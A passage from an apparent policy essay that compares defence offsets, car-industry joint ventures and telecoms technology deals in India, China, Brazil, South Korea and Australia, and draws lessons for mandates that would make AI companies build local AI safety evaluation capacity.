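Sellers have since caught up with much of the backlog. By December 2025, obligations of $10.02 billion had fallen due under 56 contracts, and sellers claimed to have discharged $9.45 billion, or 94 per cent, up from 59 per cent in 2018. *Par Panel Asks Def Ministry to Be Cautious*, an agency report carried by LatestLY, put total discharges at $4.59 billion in March 2022, so claims more than doubled in under four years. Over that time sellers claimed about $1.3 billion a year, roughly seven times the rate in the period the auditor examined. Much of this increase came from more obligations falling due. The ministry also allowed sellers to reschedule. In August 2022 it disclosed that 15 companies had missed their first deadline, according to Business Standard.

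The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending on behalf of Parliament, was much less satisfied. It reported in July 2026 that about 45 per cent of offset obligations remained unfulfilled on December 18, 2025, mainly because projects planned at the time of signing had not materialised.

The figures of 45 per cent and 94 per cent probably differ because they measure different things. Obligations under existing contracts total $13.2 billion and run until 2033, so about a quarter had not yet fallen due. Officials had also not finished checking about a fifth of the claims. Unclaimed obligations and unchecked claims together make up about 44 per cent of the total. If the committee's 45 per cent includes both, only a small part of it reflects sellers who missed a deadline.

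Amit Cowshish, a former financial adviser on acquisitions at the defence ministry, made a similar point in The Wire's *PAC's Retrospective Examination of Defence Offsets Seems Odd*. He thought the figures reflected slow administration rather than widespread non-compliance by sellers. But his figure for checked claims, 78.4 per cent, includes both those the accountants accepted and those they rejected. Without that split, the high rate of claims shows little more than that sellers sent in their paperwork.

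The committee's recommendations would push sellers away from direct purchases, the cheapest route, by limiting them and requiring sellers to meet at least half of their obligation through foreign investment or technology transfer. The committee wants the list of eligible technologies to include those that DRDO and Indian manufacturers are seeking and to exclude products that no longer need support, and it noted that Singapore and Taiwan had also earmarked specific areas for offsets. It would replace the existing multipliers with a single multiplier of two for key areas and technologies.

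The lower multiplier would double the cost of the technology route. In the worked example, a seller would have to spend Rs 300 crore instead of Rs 150 crore to meet the whole obligation. India would get more real spending for its credits, but without the compulsory half, sellers would have even less reason to choose technology. The two proposals therefore depend on each other. Even with a compulsory half, sellers could still offer old technology at a generous valuation, so someone would have to judge what the technology is worth.

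To strengthen enforcement, the committee also recommends binding timelines, an indemnity clause, a link between offsets and performance of the main contract, and a role for the defence accountants when contracts are drafted. Linking offsets to the main contract seems the most useful of these, because it would address the auditor's complaint that offsets had become optional. But the committee would also extend offsets to all capital acquisitions, at a rate below 30 percent. This would create many more small obligations for accountants who already have a backlog.

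It may be too late for any of this, because India appears to be replacing its offset requirement with a local-content requirement, which is easier to check. Cowshish writes that India has signed no new offset contract in the past five years, partly because it now favours domestic suppliers and buys many major systems through deals between governments, which are exempt. The ministry told the committee that it planned to restrict offsets largely to aircraft repair facilities and advanced technology, but the draft procurement procedure it published in February 2026 contains no offset guidelines. Instead, foreign sellers' products would need 30 per cent Indian content, ThePrint reported.

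### Price and favouritism

A seller may include the expected cost of offsets in its price and then not deliver them. If it included Rs 150 crore for offsets and spends nothing on them, it keeps the money. The auditor observed that failure to fulfil offsets "is a direct benefit to the vendor", especially after the main contract has ended.

In the worked example, the price increase of 20 to 30 per cent in the Belgian estimate that Behera cites would cost India Rs 400 to 600 crore on a Rs 2,000 crore purchase. Even a 10 per cent increase would cost Rs 200 crore, more than the Rs 150 crore that the seller has to spend under a multiplier of four. India would do better to pay for the technology directly. But the Belgian figure may not apply to India, where sellers could reasonably have expected lax enforcement and might have raised their prices by less. India's discharge figures can't show how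 much prices rose, because they leave out what the same weapons would have cost without offsets.

Offsets also slowed the weapons purchases. According to the auditor, sellers could not submit offset proposals that met the requirements, and evaluating the proposals delayed the main contracts. An AI mandate might similarly delay a safety agreement while officials argued over what counted as training.

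Corruption is a risk because the seller, not the ministry, picks the Indian firm that receives the business. A seller that wants to please a politician can choose the politician's friend as a partner, and no public money changes hands directly. A rule change in August 2015 made this harder to spot by letting sellers name their partners and products much later, as Baruah reported in another article. In the Rafale case, opposition politicians accused the government of steering offset work towards a favoured businessman. The government and Dassault denied this, and in 2018 India's Supreme Court declined to order an investigation.

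The Indian audit shows that the benefits were concentrated, though it does not measure how common such favouritism is. In a sample of 28 contracts, three Indian partners held 59 per cent of the offset projects, according to Raghu. He takes this as a sign that few Indian firms had the necessary ability. That explanation involves no wrongdoing, but it may be more worrying for a country starting from nothing. An AI mandate would probably have the same problem, since many countries have only one or two university groups that could use the money.

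### Orders for Indian suppliers

Defenders of India's policy can reply that the auditor looked for the wrong thing. Cowshish argues that offsets were never likely to be a reliable way to get cutting-edge military technology. They could bring orders, though, and the policy did build up a supplier base. By December 2025 there were 350 Indian offset partners, of which more than 95 per cent were private companies and 146 were small or medium-sized.

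The ministry credits offset projects with helping to establish skills in titanium forging, advanced composites, precision machining and complex aircraft structures. These valuable skills fit the example of TAL's floor beams for Boeing. An aircraft maker that installs the floor beams it buys has a strong reason to reject bad ones and explain what was wrong with them. A seller that provides a training course as a side condition of a sale has no such reason to care whether the students learn anything.

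It is hard to tell how much of this business India would have won without the policy. India has low wages and many engineers, and Boeing and Airbus buy parts wherever they can get them cheaply. The policy may have brought Indian firms to their attention sooner, or it may have given them credit for purchases they were already planning. India's defence exports grew from Rs 1,000 crore in 2014–15 to Rs 23,622 crore in 2024–25, but the government was promoting domestic defence production in many other ways over the same period. The whole defence sector received only about Rs 2,274 crore in foreign investment from September 2020, when India relaxed its limits on foreign ownership, to December 2025. By then, offset claims had reached Rs 81,800 crore.

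The AI equivalent would be for a company to buy testing work from local firms. OpenAI could pay a laboratory in Dhaka to find out whether its safeguards hold up in Bengali. Because it would use the results, it would have some reason to make sure the laboratory did the job properly, and this might teach more than a compulsory course. But a laboratory that depends on the company it tests has a conflict of interest, which a parts supplier that depends on its customer does not. The company might also teach only the narrow skills it needed, or spend the money on data labelling, which would count as a local purchase but teach nobody how to evaluate a model.

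### South Korea's aircraft industry

Raghu harshly criticises India's policy but thinks better-run programmes can work. He lists Spain, Brazil, Turkey, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as fairly successful, and mentions a belief that the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer grew out of technology acquired through offsets. He gives no figures for any of these examples.

South Korea has gained more from offsets. In the 1980s its workers assembled American F-5 fighters from kits. In the 1990s it bought 120 F-16s and had most of them assembled or built at home. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, then helped Korean engineers design the T-50, a supersonic training jet that first flew in 2002. South Korea has exported the T-50 family to countries including Indonesia, the Philippines and Poland. Its own fighter, the KF-21, first flew in 2022, although the United States had refused to share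 some of the technologies South Korea wanted for it.

Offsets were only part of the reason. The Korean government paid most of the cost of developing the T-50 and supported the industry for decades. Korean engineers had also gained experience from the F-5 and F-16 work before Lockheed helped them with a new design, broadly in line with Cohen and Levinthal's theory. South Korea did more than India to direct the help it received, which is why Behera holds it up as a model. It is hard to say how far the industry would have got with the same government spending but no offset demands.

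Lockheed stood to gain from helping Korea build a good aeroplane because it invested in the T-50 and later entered a version of it in a US Air Force competition. Dassault would have gained much less from a better Indian engine. The lack of a similar incentive may be the biggest obstacle to copying the Korean approach for AI safety, since an AI company has little to gain commercially from a good evaluator.

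## Car industry mandates and how much they taught

Dassault had little to gain from a better Indian fighter engine. Foreign carmakers in China had even less reason to teach their local partners, who were likely to become competitors. Some of the foreign carmakers' knowledge reached Chinese firms anyway, through workers who changed jobs and suppliers that served several customers. Economists estimate that the learning caused by China's joint-venture requirement accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement in Chinese cars.

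### China's joint-venture requirement

China made only 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978. That October, a delegation from General Motors suggested a joint venture in which the foreign company would contribute designs and know-how and a Chinese firm the factory and workers. General Motors' board rejected the idea, and the company did not enter China until 1997. American Motors set up the first joint venture in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in 1984.

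These early ventures taught very little. China charged tariffs of around 200 per cent on imported cars but much less on parts, so the foreign partners shipped complete sets of parts, known as "knockdown kits", for assembly in China. They could profitably sell outdated models because they had few competitors. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required joint ventures to set up research centres, encouraged the use of local parts and capped the foreign share at 50 per cent. It lifted the cap in 2022.

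Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, studied what Chinese partners learned under these rules. They found that affiliation with a joint venture accounted for 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the partners' own models between 2001 and 2014. A working version (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) has the same figure and explains the method in detail.

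The data come from J.D. Power, a market research company that surveys new car owners. One survey has more than 200 questions about faults in the first 90 days, from engines that will not start to broken cup holders. A second measures how much owners like features such as braking and seats. Together they cover nineteen aspects of quality for models that make up over 90 per cent of Chinese sales.

The table gives the average number of faults per 100 vehicles. "Affiliated" models are those that the Chinese partners in joint ventures designed and sold under their own brands.

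| Type of model | 2001–03 | 2014 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-venture models | 276 | 95 | 181 |
| Affiliated Chinese models | 485 | 123 | 362 |
| Other Chinese models | 348 | 133 | 215 |

The number of faults fell by 147 more in affiliated models than in other Chinese models, but the joint ventures shouldn't be credited with the whole difference. The affiliated firms started further behind, so they had more room to improve. They were also all state-owned, while many of the others were private. They sold no cars of their own before they had foreign partners, so there is no earlier record to compare.

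Bai and colleagues therefore looked at what each car was good at. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's joint venture with First Auto Works (FAW) makes fuel-efficient ones. If the Chinese partners learn from these ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have unusually good engines and FAW's should be unusually fuel-efficient.

To test this, they first removed each model's overall quality in a given year and what was typical of its type of car, such as good engines in large SUVs. This left each model's relative strengths and weaknesses. They then paired every Chinese model with every joint-venture model on sale in the same year, which gave 13,946 pairs, and checked whether strengths matched more closely in the 723 affiliated pairs than in the others.

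The partners' own models shared the quality strengths of the joint-venture models, but only moderately. Within the same class of car, about 9.8 per cent of a joint-venture model's advantage on an aspect of quality also appeared in the partner's own models. This similarity was 17 per cent as strong as that between two models from the same joint venture.

To turn this into an effect on faults, Bai and colleagues assumed that a partner closes a fixed share of the quality gap:

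q = δ + ρ(Q − δ)

Here q is the number of faults in the partner's car, δ is the number it would have had without any spillover, Q is the number in the joint venture's car, and ρ is the share of the gap that the spillover closes. Affiliated models had 498 faults in 2001 and joint-venture models averaged 179 over the whole period, a gap of 319. With ρ at 0.098, the spillover removed about 31 faults, which is 8.3 per cent of the 375 by which affiliated models improved.

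The evidence weighs against three other explanations for the matching strengths. Foreign companies probably did not choose partners that were already good at the same things, because the effect appears only in ventures formed before 2000, when the Chinese partners had almost no experience of making passenger cars. Local conditions do not seem to explain the similarity either, because the effect persists when the partners build in different provinces. Chinese firms also do not seem to have been copying a famous partner's image, because the better-known partnerships did not produce more similar cars. In surveys, 74 per cent of consumers knew of the link between BMW and Brilliance, while only 7 per cent knew of one between the French group PSA and Changan.

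Learning was also slow. Bai and colleagues found a clear effect only in partnerships more than ten years old. Shanghai's state carmaker partnered with Volkswagen in 1984 but did not launch its own brand, Roewe, until 2006.

### Workers and suppliers

Formal sales of technology explain almost none of the effect. Chinese records list 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry between 2001 and 2019, and only 27 of them came from a joint venture.

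Workers were probably a more important channel. Bai and colleagues collected the employment histories of 52,898 people on the Chinese version of LinkedIn who had worked for joint ventures or domestic carmakers. Of the 617 who had moved from a joint venture to a domestic firm, 27 per cent went to the joint venture's own Chinese partner, compared with about 9 per cent if they had moved at random. Pairs of firms that exchanged more workers also had more similar strengths, and this accounts for 34 per cent of the spillover to partners.

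Shared suppliers account for another 14 per cent. Affiliated pairs of models shared 12 parts suppliers on average, compared with 5.4 for unaffiliated pairs. A supplier that learns to meet BMW's standard for an engine part can sell a similar part to Brilliance.

Both percentages are less reliable than the 8.3 per cent. Firms that were already becoming more alike might have hired each other's workers and used the same suppliers for that reason, so Bai and colleagues do not claim that either channel caused the learning. LinkedIn also covers only some workers, presumably more engineers and managers than assembly-line workers. The two channels leave about half of the spillover unexplained. Some of the rest may have come from watching the joint venture at work, because the effect grew with the number of cars the venture had made but not with the Chinese partner's own production experience.

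Nearly three-quarters of the workers who left joint ventures for domestic firms went to companies other than the partner. The Chinese government had told foreign carmakers whom to work with, but it did not control where the knowledge went. This spread of knowledge was probably good for China, since those workers helped other Chinese carmakers improve too.

### Why the requirement was not the main driver

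In an early draft, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2019) concluded that the requirement helped Chinese firms learn but was "not a prerequisite" for learning, and was not the main cause of their overall improvement. The last conclusion follows fairly directly from the later estimate, in which other causes explain more than nine-tenths of the improvement in affiliated models. The industry was growing quickly, and competition forced all of its firms to improve, including the 48 that were each making more than 10,000 cars a year by 2014.

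The argument that the requirement was unnecessary rests on the other Chinese carmakers, which had no foreign partners but still cut their faults from 348 to 133 per 100 vehicles. Workers and suppliers also brought them knowledge, and could have done so even if foreign companies had owned their Chinese factories outright.

But the 8.3 per cent is only the extra benefit of being a partner. The comparison between affiliated and unaffiliated firms leaves out any quality gains the joint ventures brought to the whole industry. Without the requirement, foreign carmakers might have built fewer factories in China, or they might have brought better technology because they could protect it. The 2024 version states that it does not test what would have happened if China had never adopted the policy. So the estimate is good evidence that formal partnership added little, but much weaker evidence about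 what the whole policy achieved.

A study of all Chinese industries suggests that the form of ownership matters more. In *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, Jiang, Keller and colleagues used administrative data on firms and found that foreign investors chose Chinese partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative. After allowing for this, they still found gains for the partners and for other Chinese firms. They estimate that joint ventures benefited other firms in the same industry perhaps twice as much as wholly foreign-owned investment did. Firms that did a lot of their own research gained most, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict.

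The joint ventures may also have done harm that the car study could not detect. A state carmaker that earned good money from Volkswagens had less need to design a car of its own. Most affiliated firms had few brands of their own before 2000, and state-owned carmakers concentrated on short-term production and sales targets. Their own cars, when they appeared, were the worst on the market, with 485 faults per 100 vehicles against 348 for firms without partners. That could reflect old state firms starting late. But Bai and colleagues remove each model's overall quality before comparing strengths, so their method would miss a joint venture that made its partner complacent about everything. A firm could learn a lot about engines from BMW and still put less effort into its own cars than it would have alone.

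The foreign companies often did well from the arrangement. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that joint ventures in China benefited large American firms at the expense of small American firms and workers' real wages, and that banning the ventures from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2 per cent. A frontier AI company might similarly accept a demand that its own government dislikes.

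### Brazil's Inovar-Auto

Brazil has protected its car industry for most of the period since the 1950s. By 1960 it required more than 90 per cent local content, and the number of carmakers in the country rose from two in the early 1950s to 11 in 1961. These policies built a big industry, but in the World Bank report *Inovar auto*, Sturgeon, Lima Chagas and Barnes describe low productivity, high consumer prices and almost no innovation. They do not, however, think it accurate to say that the policies failed.

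Brazil's Inovar-Auto programme, which ran from 2013 to 2017, was meant to make the car industry more innovative. Brazil added 30 percentage points to its tax on cars and gave companies that built cars there credits to cancel the increase. They earned the full credit only if they bought enough Brazilian parts. TransportPolicy.net's *Brazil* lists further conditions, including minimum spending on research, which rose from 0.15 per cent in 2013 to 0.50 per cent from 2015, and on engineering, which rose from 0.50 to 1.00 per cent.

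The programme cut the growth rate of finished-vehicle imports by 21 percentage points, according to Ornelas and Puccio (2020). Their paper, *Reopening Pandora's Box in Search of a WTO-Compatible Industrial Policy*, compared the car industry with 54 other Brazilian manufacturing sectors before and after the programme began. Imports of parts, which the local-content rule was supposed to replace, moved much as imports did in the rest of manufacturing. Ornelas and Puccio also found no measurable effect on exports, which they used as a stand-in for productivity because more productive firms tend to export more. Exports are a rough guide, since a foreign carmaker may prefer to supply other countries from elsewhere, but a big gain in productivity should probably have shown up in them.

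Local output did not clearly rise either. Niquito and Carraro (2021), in *Efeitos do programa Inovar-Auto sobre a indústria de veículos no Brasil*, estimated what would have happened without the programme by building a "synthetic Brazil", a weighted average of other countries, mainly France, China and Argentina, whose vehicle production had followed Brazil's closely until 2012. Actual Brazilian production was below this estimate from 2014. But when they repeated the exercise for countries with no such programme, some of the gaps were just as large, so they could not attribute Brazil's to the policy.

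Niquito and Carraro then compared carmaking with other Brazilian industries. They found that the value added by the car industry fell, with some signs of lower employment and costs. Investment in fixed assets seemed to rise, but not reliably. Brazil was in a severe recession for much of the programme, which may have hit carmakers harder than other manufacturers, so they are cautious about blaming the programme for the fall. The government gave up about R$6.8 billion in tax. An earlier simulation they cite had predicted 3.9 per cent more cars and 3.8 per cent more demand for labour.

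Brazilian cars became more efficient. Companies had to cut fuel use by at least 12 per cent or pay a fine, and they got a further tax cut if they reached 15 or 18 per cent. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Imported efficiency* reports that average consumption fell by 15.46 per cent between 2012 and 2017. Gábor Deák, an adviser to a Brazilian engineers' society and the parts makers' union, thought the improvement would probably not have happened without the programme. But nearly all the technology came from the foreign carmakers' parent companies. Brazilian engineers mainly adapted it to engines that run on either petrol or ethanol, a useful but narrow skill.

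The research requirement produced much less. Adriana Marotti, who studies the industry at the University of São Paulo, told Pesquisa FAPESP that carmakers counted small changes to a model's chassis as research, and that the number of patents was always close to zero. She thought the rules never clearly defined research. Her colleague Roberto Marx criticised the lack of rigorous monitoring, and the science ministry had no data on research in the sector. Officials could test a car's fuel consumption but had no comparable way to check whether a company had done research worth paying for.

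Both kinds of target would be hard to use in an AI mandate. A government could require models to refuse dangerous requests in Portuguese and test whether they do, much as Brazil did with fuel. But the company would probably meet the target from its head office, and Brazilians would get a safer model without learning how to test one. Requiring companies to spend money on local safety research would target local skill more directly, but they could relabel ordinary product work, such as translating a chatbot's menus, as research.

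### Australia's closed factories

A small market limits what any of these policies can do. The Productivity Commission's *Australia's automotive manufacturing industry* (2014) reviewed government assistance to carmakers after Ford, Holden and Toyota had all announced they would stop making cars there. According to SBS's *Car production in Australia below par*, every Australian assembly plant produced well below the 200,000 to 300,000 vehicles a year it needed to compete on cost. Labour also cost much more than in Thailand or Mexico.

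The Commission studied assistance in general, so its findings do not show what local-content rules alone would have done. They do show that decades of support can end with no factories if a market is too small to sustain them. An evaluation laboratory does not need sales of 200,000 units, but it may still need a steady supply of models to test, because evaluators with one project a year will lose their skills or leave.

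### Staff moves and shared suppliers in AI evaluation

AI evaluators can also move between employers. Someone who has spent three years testing models at a frontier company knows which tests give misleading results and how to tell when a model is performing below its ability. Much of this is hard to write down, so a national institute might learn more from hiring that person than from a donated manual.

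The joint ventures in China employed local people to make the cars, but a frontier AI company's evaluators may all work in San Francisco or London. An AI mandate would therefore have to create local evaluation jobs before workers could take skills from those jobs to other employers. The country would also gain much less if contracts stopped employees from working for a public institute or from using what they know about unreleased models.

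Trained staff who leave also need local jobs to go to. Most of those who left the joint ventures for domestic firms joined other Chinese carmakers, so their knowledge stayed in the country. A trained evaluator in Dhaka might have many possible employers abroad but only one at home, the national institute. If the institute has no vacancy, the mandate could train staff for foreign companies.

In AI, the equivalent of a shared supplier is an independent testing firm that works for several AI companies and for the government. It could learn a demanding method on a contract with OpenAI and apply it in an assessment for the health ministry. This route is appealing because it needs no formal partnership. But an AI company may forbid the firm to reuse anything it learned about the company's models, whereas a car supplier can fairly easily make similar engine parts for BMW and Brilliance. The testing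 firm would also have a conflict of interest, because the companies it tests would be paying it.

Suppliers and workers account for about half of the measured spillover in China, and the rest may depend more on daily contact with a working factory. A course or a short placement would be a poor substitute for that contact. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for local staff to test unreleased models alongside the company's own team and see which results the company acts on. AI companies have much stronger reasons to restrict this access than to refuse to fund a course.

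The comparison with cars is probably weakest on timing. A partnership that took more than ten years to show results would be of little use to AI evaluators, whose methods quickly go out of date. But a few dozen evaluators should be able to learn faster than a state carmaker with factories to rebuild. The Chinese evidence cannot show how much faster, because the carmakers had to learn to make a product, not just test one.

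## Telecoms equipment and the institutions that received it

Chinese carmakers worked with foreign partners for more than ten years before they clearly benefited. A South Korean research institute took about four years to turn an American mobile phone technology that no phone company had used into a commercial service. The institute already knew how to build telephone systems, so its speed fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity. Telecoms is a good test of the theory because China, India and Brazil also sought foreign technology for similar equipment and got very different results.

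### South Korea's bargain with Qualcomm

In the 1980s the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a research body funded by the South Korean government, developed TDX, a series of digital telephone exchanges, the machines that connect one caller's line to another's. It then turned to mobile phones. South Korea had 80,000 mobile subscribers at the end of 1990, according to ETRI's Korean-language history, *이동통신강국을 세운 주역*. The number was at least doubling every year, and the analogue network could not handle the growth.

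ETRI first planned a digital system in which phones take turns on the same frequency. But European and North American companies were already close to selling such systems, and ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era* explains that Korea risked depending on them once again. Qualcomm, a young San Diego company, had an alternative called code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which many phones use the same frequency at once and the network tells them apart by a code. CDMA promised about three times the capacity of the turn-taking system, but nobody had yet run it as a public service.

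Qualcomm agreed to develop a complete system jointly with the Koreans and to give them a share of some of the royalties it would earn in Korea. No law compelled it to do so. The economist Keun Lee (2005), in *Making a Technological Catch-up*, explains that Qualcomm needed research money, engineers and manufacturing skill to bring CDMA to market, and that ETRI had chosen the company after assessing the alternatives. The deal was therefore closer to a trade than to a mandate, although the government could offer a national market, which no private partner could. Qualcomm dates the agreement to April 1992. ETRI says the two sides signed a joint development plan in May 1991, which may have been an earlier document.

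ETRI spent the first stage mostly studying the theory. The selection of Korean manufacturers then ran late, while the communications ministry brought the deadline forward by two years, to 1995. Rather than wait for Qualcomm's blueprints, ETRI worked out the detailed design itself from a top-level one and connected Qualcomm's test system to its own TDX-10 exchange. The new system carried its first call in April 1994, and commercial service began two years later. An institute that had never built an exchange would have had to wait for the blueprints. This account comes from ETRI's history of its own success, which may exaggerate its independence, but Qualcomm (2006) also credited its Korean partners with adding their own developments to its patented technology.

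The size of the royalty share remains unconfirmed. Press reports have often given a percentage, but Qualcomm said in 2006 that it could not disclose the terms. ETRI took Qualcomm to arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce in October 1998, and the tribunal ruled for ETRI in December 2000. It ordered Qualcomm to pay damages, interest and costs, and declared that it had to share certain future royalties on products sold in Korea. Qualcomm's *Form 10-Q* (2001) records a charge of $69 million plus $8 million in interest. *Court rules Qualcomm must share Korean royalties* (Gregson, 2000) reported a roughly matching one-time charge of about $80 million for the period from 1992 to September 2000. Qualcomm's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001), lists a lower figure of $62 million for an arbitration decision, presumably the same one. The duty to share ended in the 2006 financial year.

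According to Qualcomm's annual report for 1996, Lucent and Motorola also had a right to a percentage of what other licensees paid. Large partners could therefore get a royalty share through ordinary bargaining, and it was not a special concession to a government. ETRI's terms also proved easier to enforce than the penalties in India's offset programme, because ETRI had a contract, a neutral tribunal and a debt that an accountant could calculate. If an AI company promised to train evaluators and did it badly, a tribunal would have much less basis for a ruling.

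Far more money went the other way, with Korean handset makers paying Qualcomm about $2.63 billion in royalties over ten years, according to a ministry estimate reported in Fierce Wireless' *South Korea's CDMA phone royalties reach $2.63B*. They paid 5.25 per cent of the factory price on phones for the home market and 5.75 per cent on exports. The $514 million they paid for 2005 implies sales of $9 billion to $10 billion at those rates. Korea had learned to make phones on a large scale, but it still depended on Qualcomm for the central component. When the Korean competition authority fined Qualcomm in 2009, it put the company's share of the country's CDMA modem chips at about 99.4 per cent.

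ETRI itself kept improving. In 1997 it formed a consortium with Korean and foreign companies to develop third-generation mobile networks, according to its own *Ushering in the Third Generation*. In 2025 it earned 50.2 billion won, about $34 million, from patents that other companies must use to meet international standards, according to ip fray's *ETRI announces $34M annual revenue from standard-essential patents* (2026).

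Korea might have built a strong phone industry without the Qualcomm deal. Samsung entered the memory-chip business in the early 1980s without government help, and it skipped the generations of chips that the government had advised it to start with. Lee also reports that private companies wanted to adopt GSM, the European mobile standard, which would have been less risky. The government made CDMA the national standard in 1994, which guaranteed these companies a home market for it. ETRI puts the output of Korea's CDMA industry from 1996 to 2001 at 42 trillion won, but without CDMA, Samsung and LG would surely have sold a lot of GSM phones. The case that the deal improved ETRI's skills is stronger than the case that it helped the Korean economy.

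### China's telephone exchanges

China asked for joint ventures. The best known, Shanghai Bell, was founded in 1984 and made digital exchanges. Its foreign partner was the Belgian subsidiary of the American company ITT, and its main Chinese shareholder was the Posts and Telecommunications Industrial Corporation (PTIC), an arm of the ministry that ran the telephone network.

Lee draws on a case study written with Qing Mu and later published as *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* (2005). The successful Chinese research happened outside the joint ventures, in other local organisations that deliberately learned from them. These organisations learned as engineers changed jobs, by watching the ventures at work, and by helping to adapt foreign equipment for use in China. As in the car industry, the knowledge spread well beyond the official partners.

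One early result was the HJD-04, a digital exchange that appeared in 1991, seven years after Shanghai Bell. An information technology centre at an army engineering institute in Zhengzhou started the project and did the research. PTIC managed and financed the project, and a factory in Luoyang produced the exchange, having previously made an older type. A digital exchange is essentially a specialised computer, so the army's engineers probably had a more useful background than those at most telephone factories.

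Shanghai Bell, the official recipient, did not become the strongest Chinese telecoms equipment company. Alcatel, the French group that had taken over ITT's telecoms business, gained majority control of Shanghai Bell in 2002. Huawei, a private company that began in 1987 by reselling other firms' equipment, passed Sweden's Ericsson in sales in 2012.

The government did a lot to help companies like Huawei. In 1996 it stopped arranging foreign loans to import exchanges and put tariffs on imported equipment. Producers in China supplied 63.1 per cent of the market in 1995 and 94.9 per cent in 1997. Those figures include the joint ventures, so they show that imports collapsed, not that Chinese companies were beating their foreign rivals. The ministry then held annual conferences where it encouraged regional telephone bureaus to buy suitable, reasonably priced Chinese equipment, and a state bank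 lent buyers the money. Chinese companies' share rose quickly from 1998, and they became the main suppliers.

Lee calls the government's role decisive and argues that protection can be justified because foreign suppliers often cut their prices once a local competitor appears. But the Chinese engineers had a working exchange about five years before the tariffs. The state's orders helped companies that had already learned to make the product, but do not explain how the engineers learned to design it.

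Market size is an obvious alternative explanation. China had hundreds of millions of people without a telephone, so even a company with a small share of the market could pay for its research. *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu 2007) concludes that the main incentive for Chinese companies to catch up was how well foreign products suited the Chinese market. Chinese companies had a further opportunity because they could redesign those products to suit local needs. Companies in a country of five million people have no opportunity of that size at home.

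The type of technology also mattered. In *Patterns of technological learning and catch‐up strategies in latecomer firms*, Shan and Jolly (2011) conclude that Chinese companies leapfrogged in digital exchanges, skipping stages the leaders had gone through, but followed the leaders' path in GSM equipment. The government and many of the companies were the same in both cases, so neither the policy nor the recipients can explain the whole difference.

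### India and Brazil

India also had a capable state laboratory, the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), set up in 1984. It designed small digital exchanges for villages and licensed them to Indian manufacturers. C-DOT looked a lot like ETRI, but India opened its market to foreign equipment makers in the 1990s, and the private companies that built most of its mobile networks bought largely from abroad.

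In 2012 the Indian government tried to bring manufacturing back by giving preference to locally made electronics, including telecoms equipment. It reserved part of its own orders for domestic manufacturers that matched the lowest bid and had added a set share of the product's value in India. It also planned to require private telephone companies to apply the preference, on security grounds, but dropped the plan in 2013 after foreign companies and governments objected. Indonesia has since applied a similar local-content rule to smartphones.

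The Indian preference required companies to add value locally but not to transfer knowledge. A company could meet it by assembling imported parts in an Indian factory, which would employ people but teach them little about design. In 2025, the state-owned telephone company BSNL put an Indian-designed 4G network into wide service, with a core supplied by C-DOT. Private companies had by then been running 4G networks on foreign equipment for more than a decade. BSNL's decision to buy an Indian system, and to wait for it, probably did more for C-DOT than the preference did. There is too little evidence to say what Indian manufacturers would have done without the preference.

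Brazil had a similar experience. In the 1980s, the research centre of Telebrás, the state telephone company, designed its own digital exchanges, which the company bought. The government privatised Telebrás in 1998, and its new owners already had suppliers abroad. Liu notes that Brazil mostly acquired technology through the subsidiaries of multinational companies, or by importing complete plants that foreign contractors designed and built. He cites earlier research finding that installing such plants does not in itself build technological ability. Brazil also required IT companies to fund local research, but this could not replace Telebrás as a customer for Brazilian exchanges.

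Lee, Mani and Mu (2012) compare the four countries directly in *Explaining Divergent Stories of Catch-up in the Telecommunication Equipment Industry*. The table covers the three where the demand and its recipient are clearest.

| | South Korea | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state sought | Joint development, a share of royalties | Joint ventures to make exchanges | Local value in government purchases |
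| Who received it | ETRI | State-owned partners; in practice, also engineers elsewhere | Any manufacturer with a factory in India |
| What they could already do | Design digital exchanges | Make older exchanges; the army centre had computing skills | Mostly assembly, although C-DOT could design |
| About ten years later | ETRI was leading work on third-generation networks | Chinese companies were selling their own exchanges | C-DOT's 4G system was not yet in wide service |
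| Rival explanation | Samsung and LG were growing anyway | A huge market and state purchasing | Private companies chose foreign equipment |

The comparison only partly supports the theory of absorptive capacity. The Korean and Chinese engineers who learned most already had relevant skills, but India and Brazil also had laboratories that could design an exchange, and this was not enough. Korea and China also had states that created demand for their engineers' products and companies that could mass-produce them. The wording of the rule seems to have mattered least. Korea got its result with an ordinary contract, and in China much of the learning happened in organisations that the joint-venture policy did not name.

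### Lessons for a new AI institute

Korea's agreement with Qualcomm would be a poor model for most countries that need an AI mandate. Lee divides technological catching up into four stages: operating foreign equipment from a manual, making products from foreign designs, designing one's own versions of existing products, and creating new products. Lee places ETRI's work with Qualcomm in the final stage. ETRI had spent more than ten years on telephone systems by then.

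In AI evaluation, the equivalent of following a manual is running published tests on open-weight models. The final stage would be developing a new testing method jointly with a frontier company. A country that opened its institute last year, or doesn't have one yet, is at the beginning. If it demanded joint development, its staff would mostly watch the company's engineers do the work.

Such a country could learn more from how Chinese engineers used the joint ventures. They gained skills partly by helping to adapt foreign telephone exchanges to Chinese conditions. AI models also need adapting to local languages and laws, and a mandate could require a company to include local evaluators in that work. The evaluators would see how a model fails in their own language, and their findings would be of some use to the company. But if the company does this work at its head office, the mandate would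 have to include funding for placements abroad.

The government would also have to keep buying from a national AI testing laboratory. The only other customers likely to buy much are the companies whose models it tests, and their money would compromise its independence. The analogy with telecoms is weakest here, because ETRI's industrial partners earned their money back from phone sales, and Chinese manufacturers had the regional telephone bureaus as customers. A law that requires independent evaluation before certain systems go into service, as Vietnam's does, could supply some of the demand, but someone would still have to fund the laboratory between assessments.

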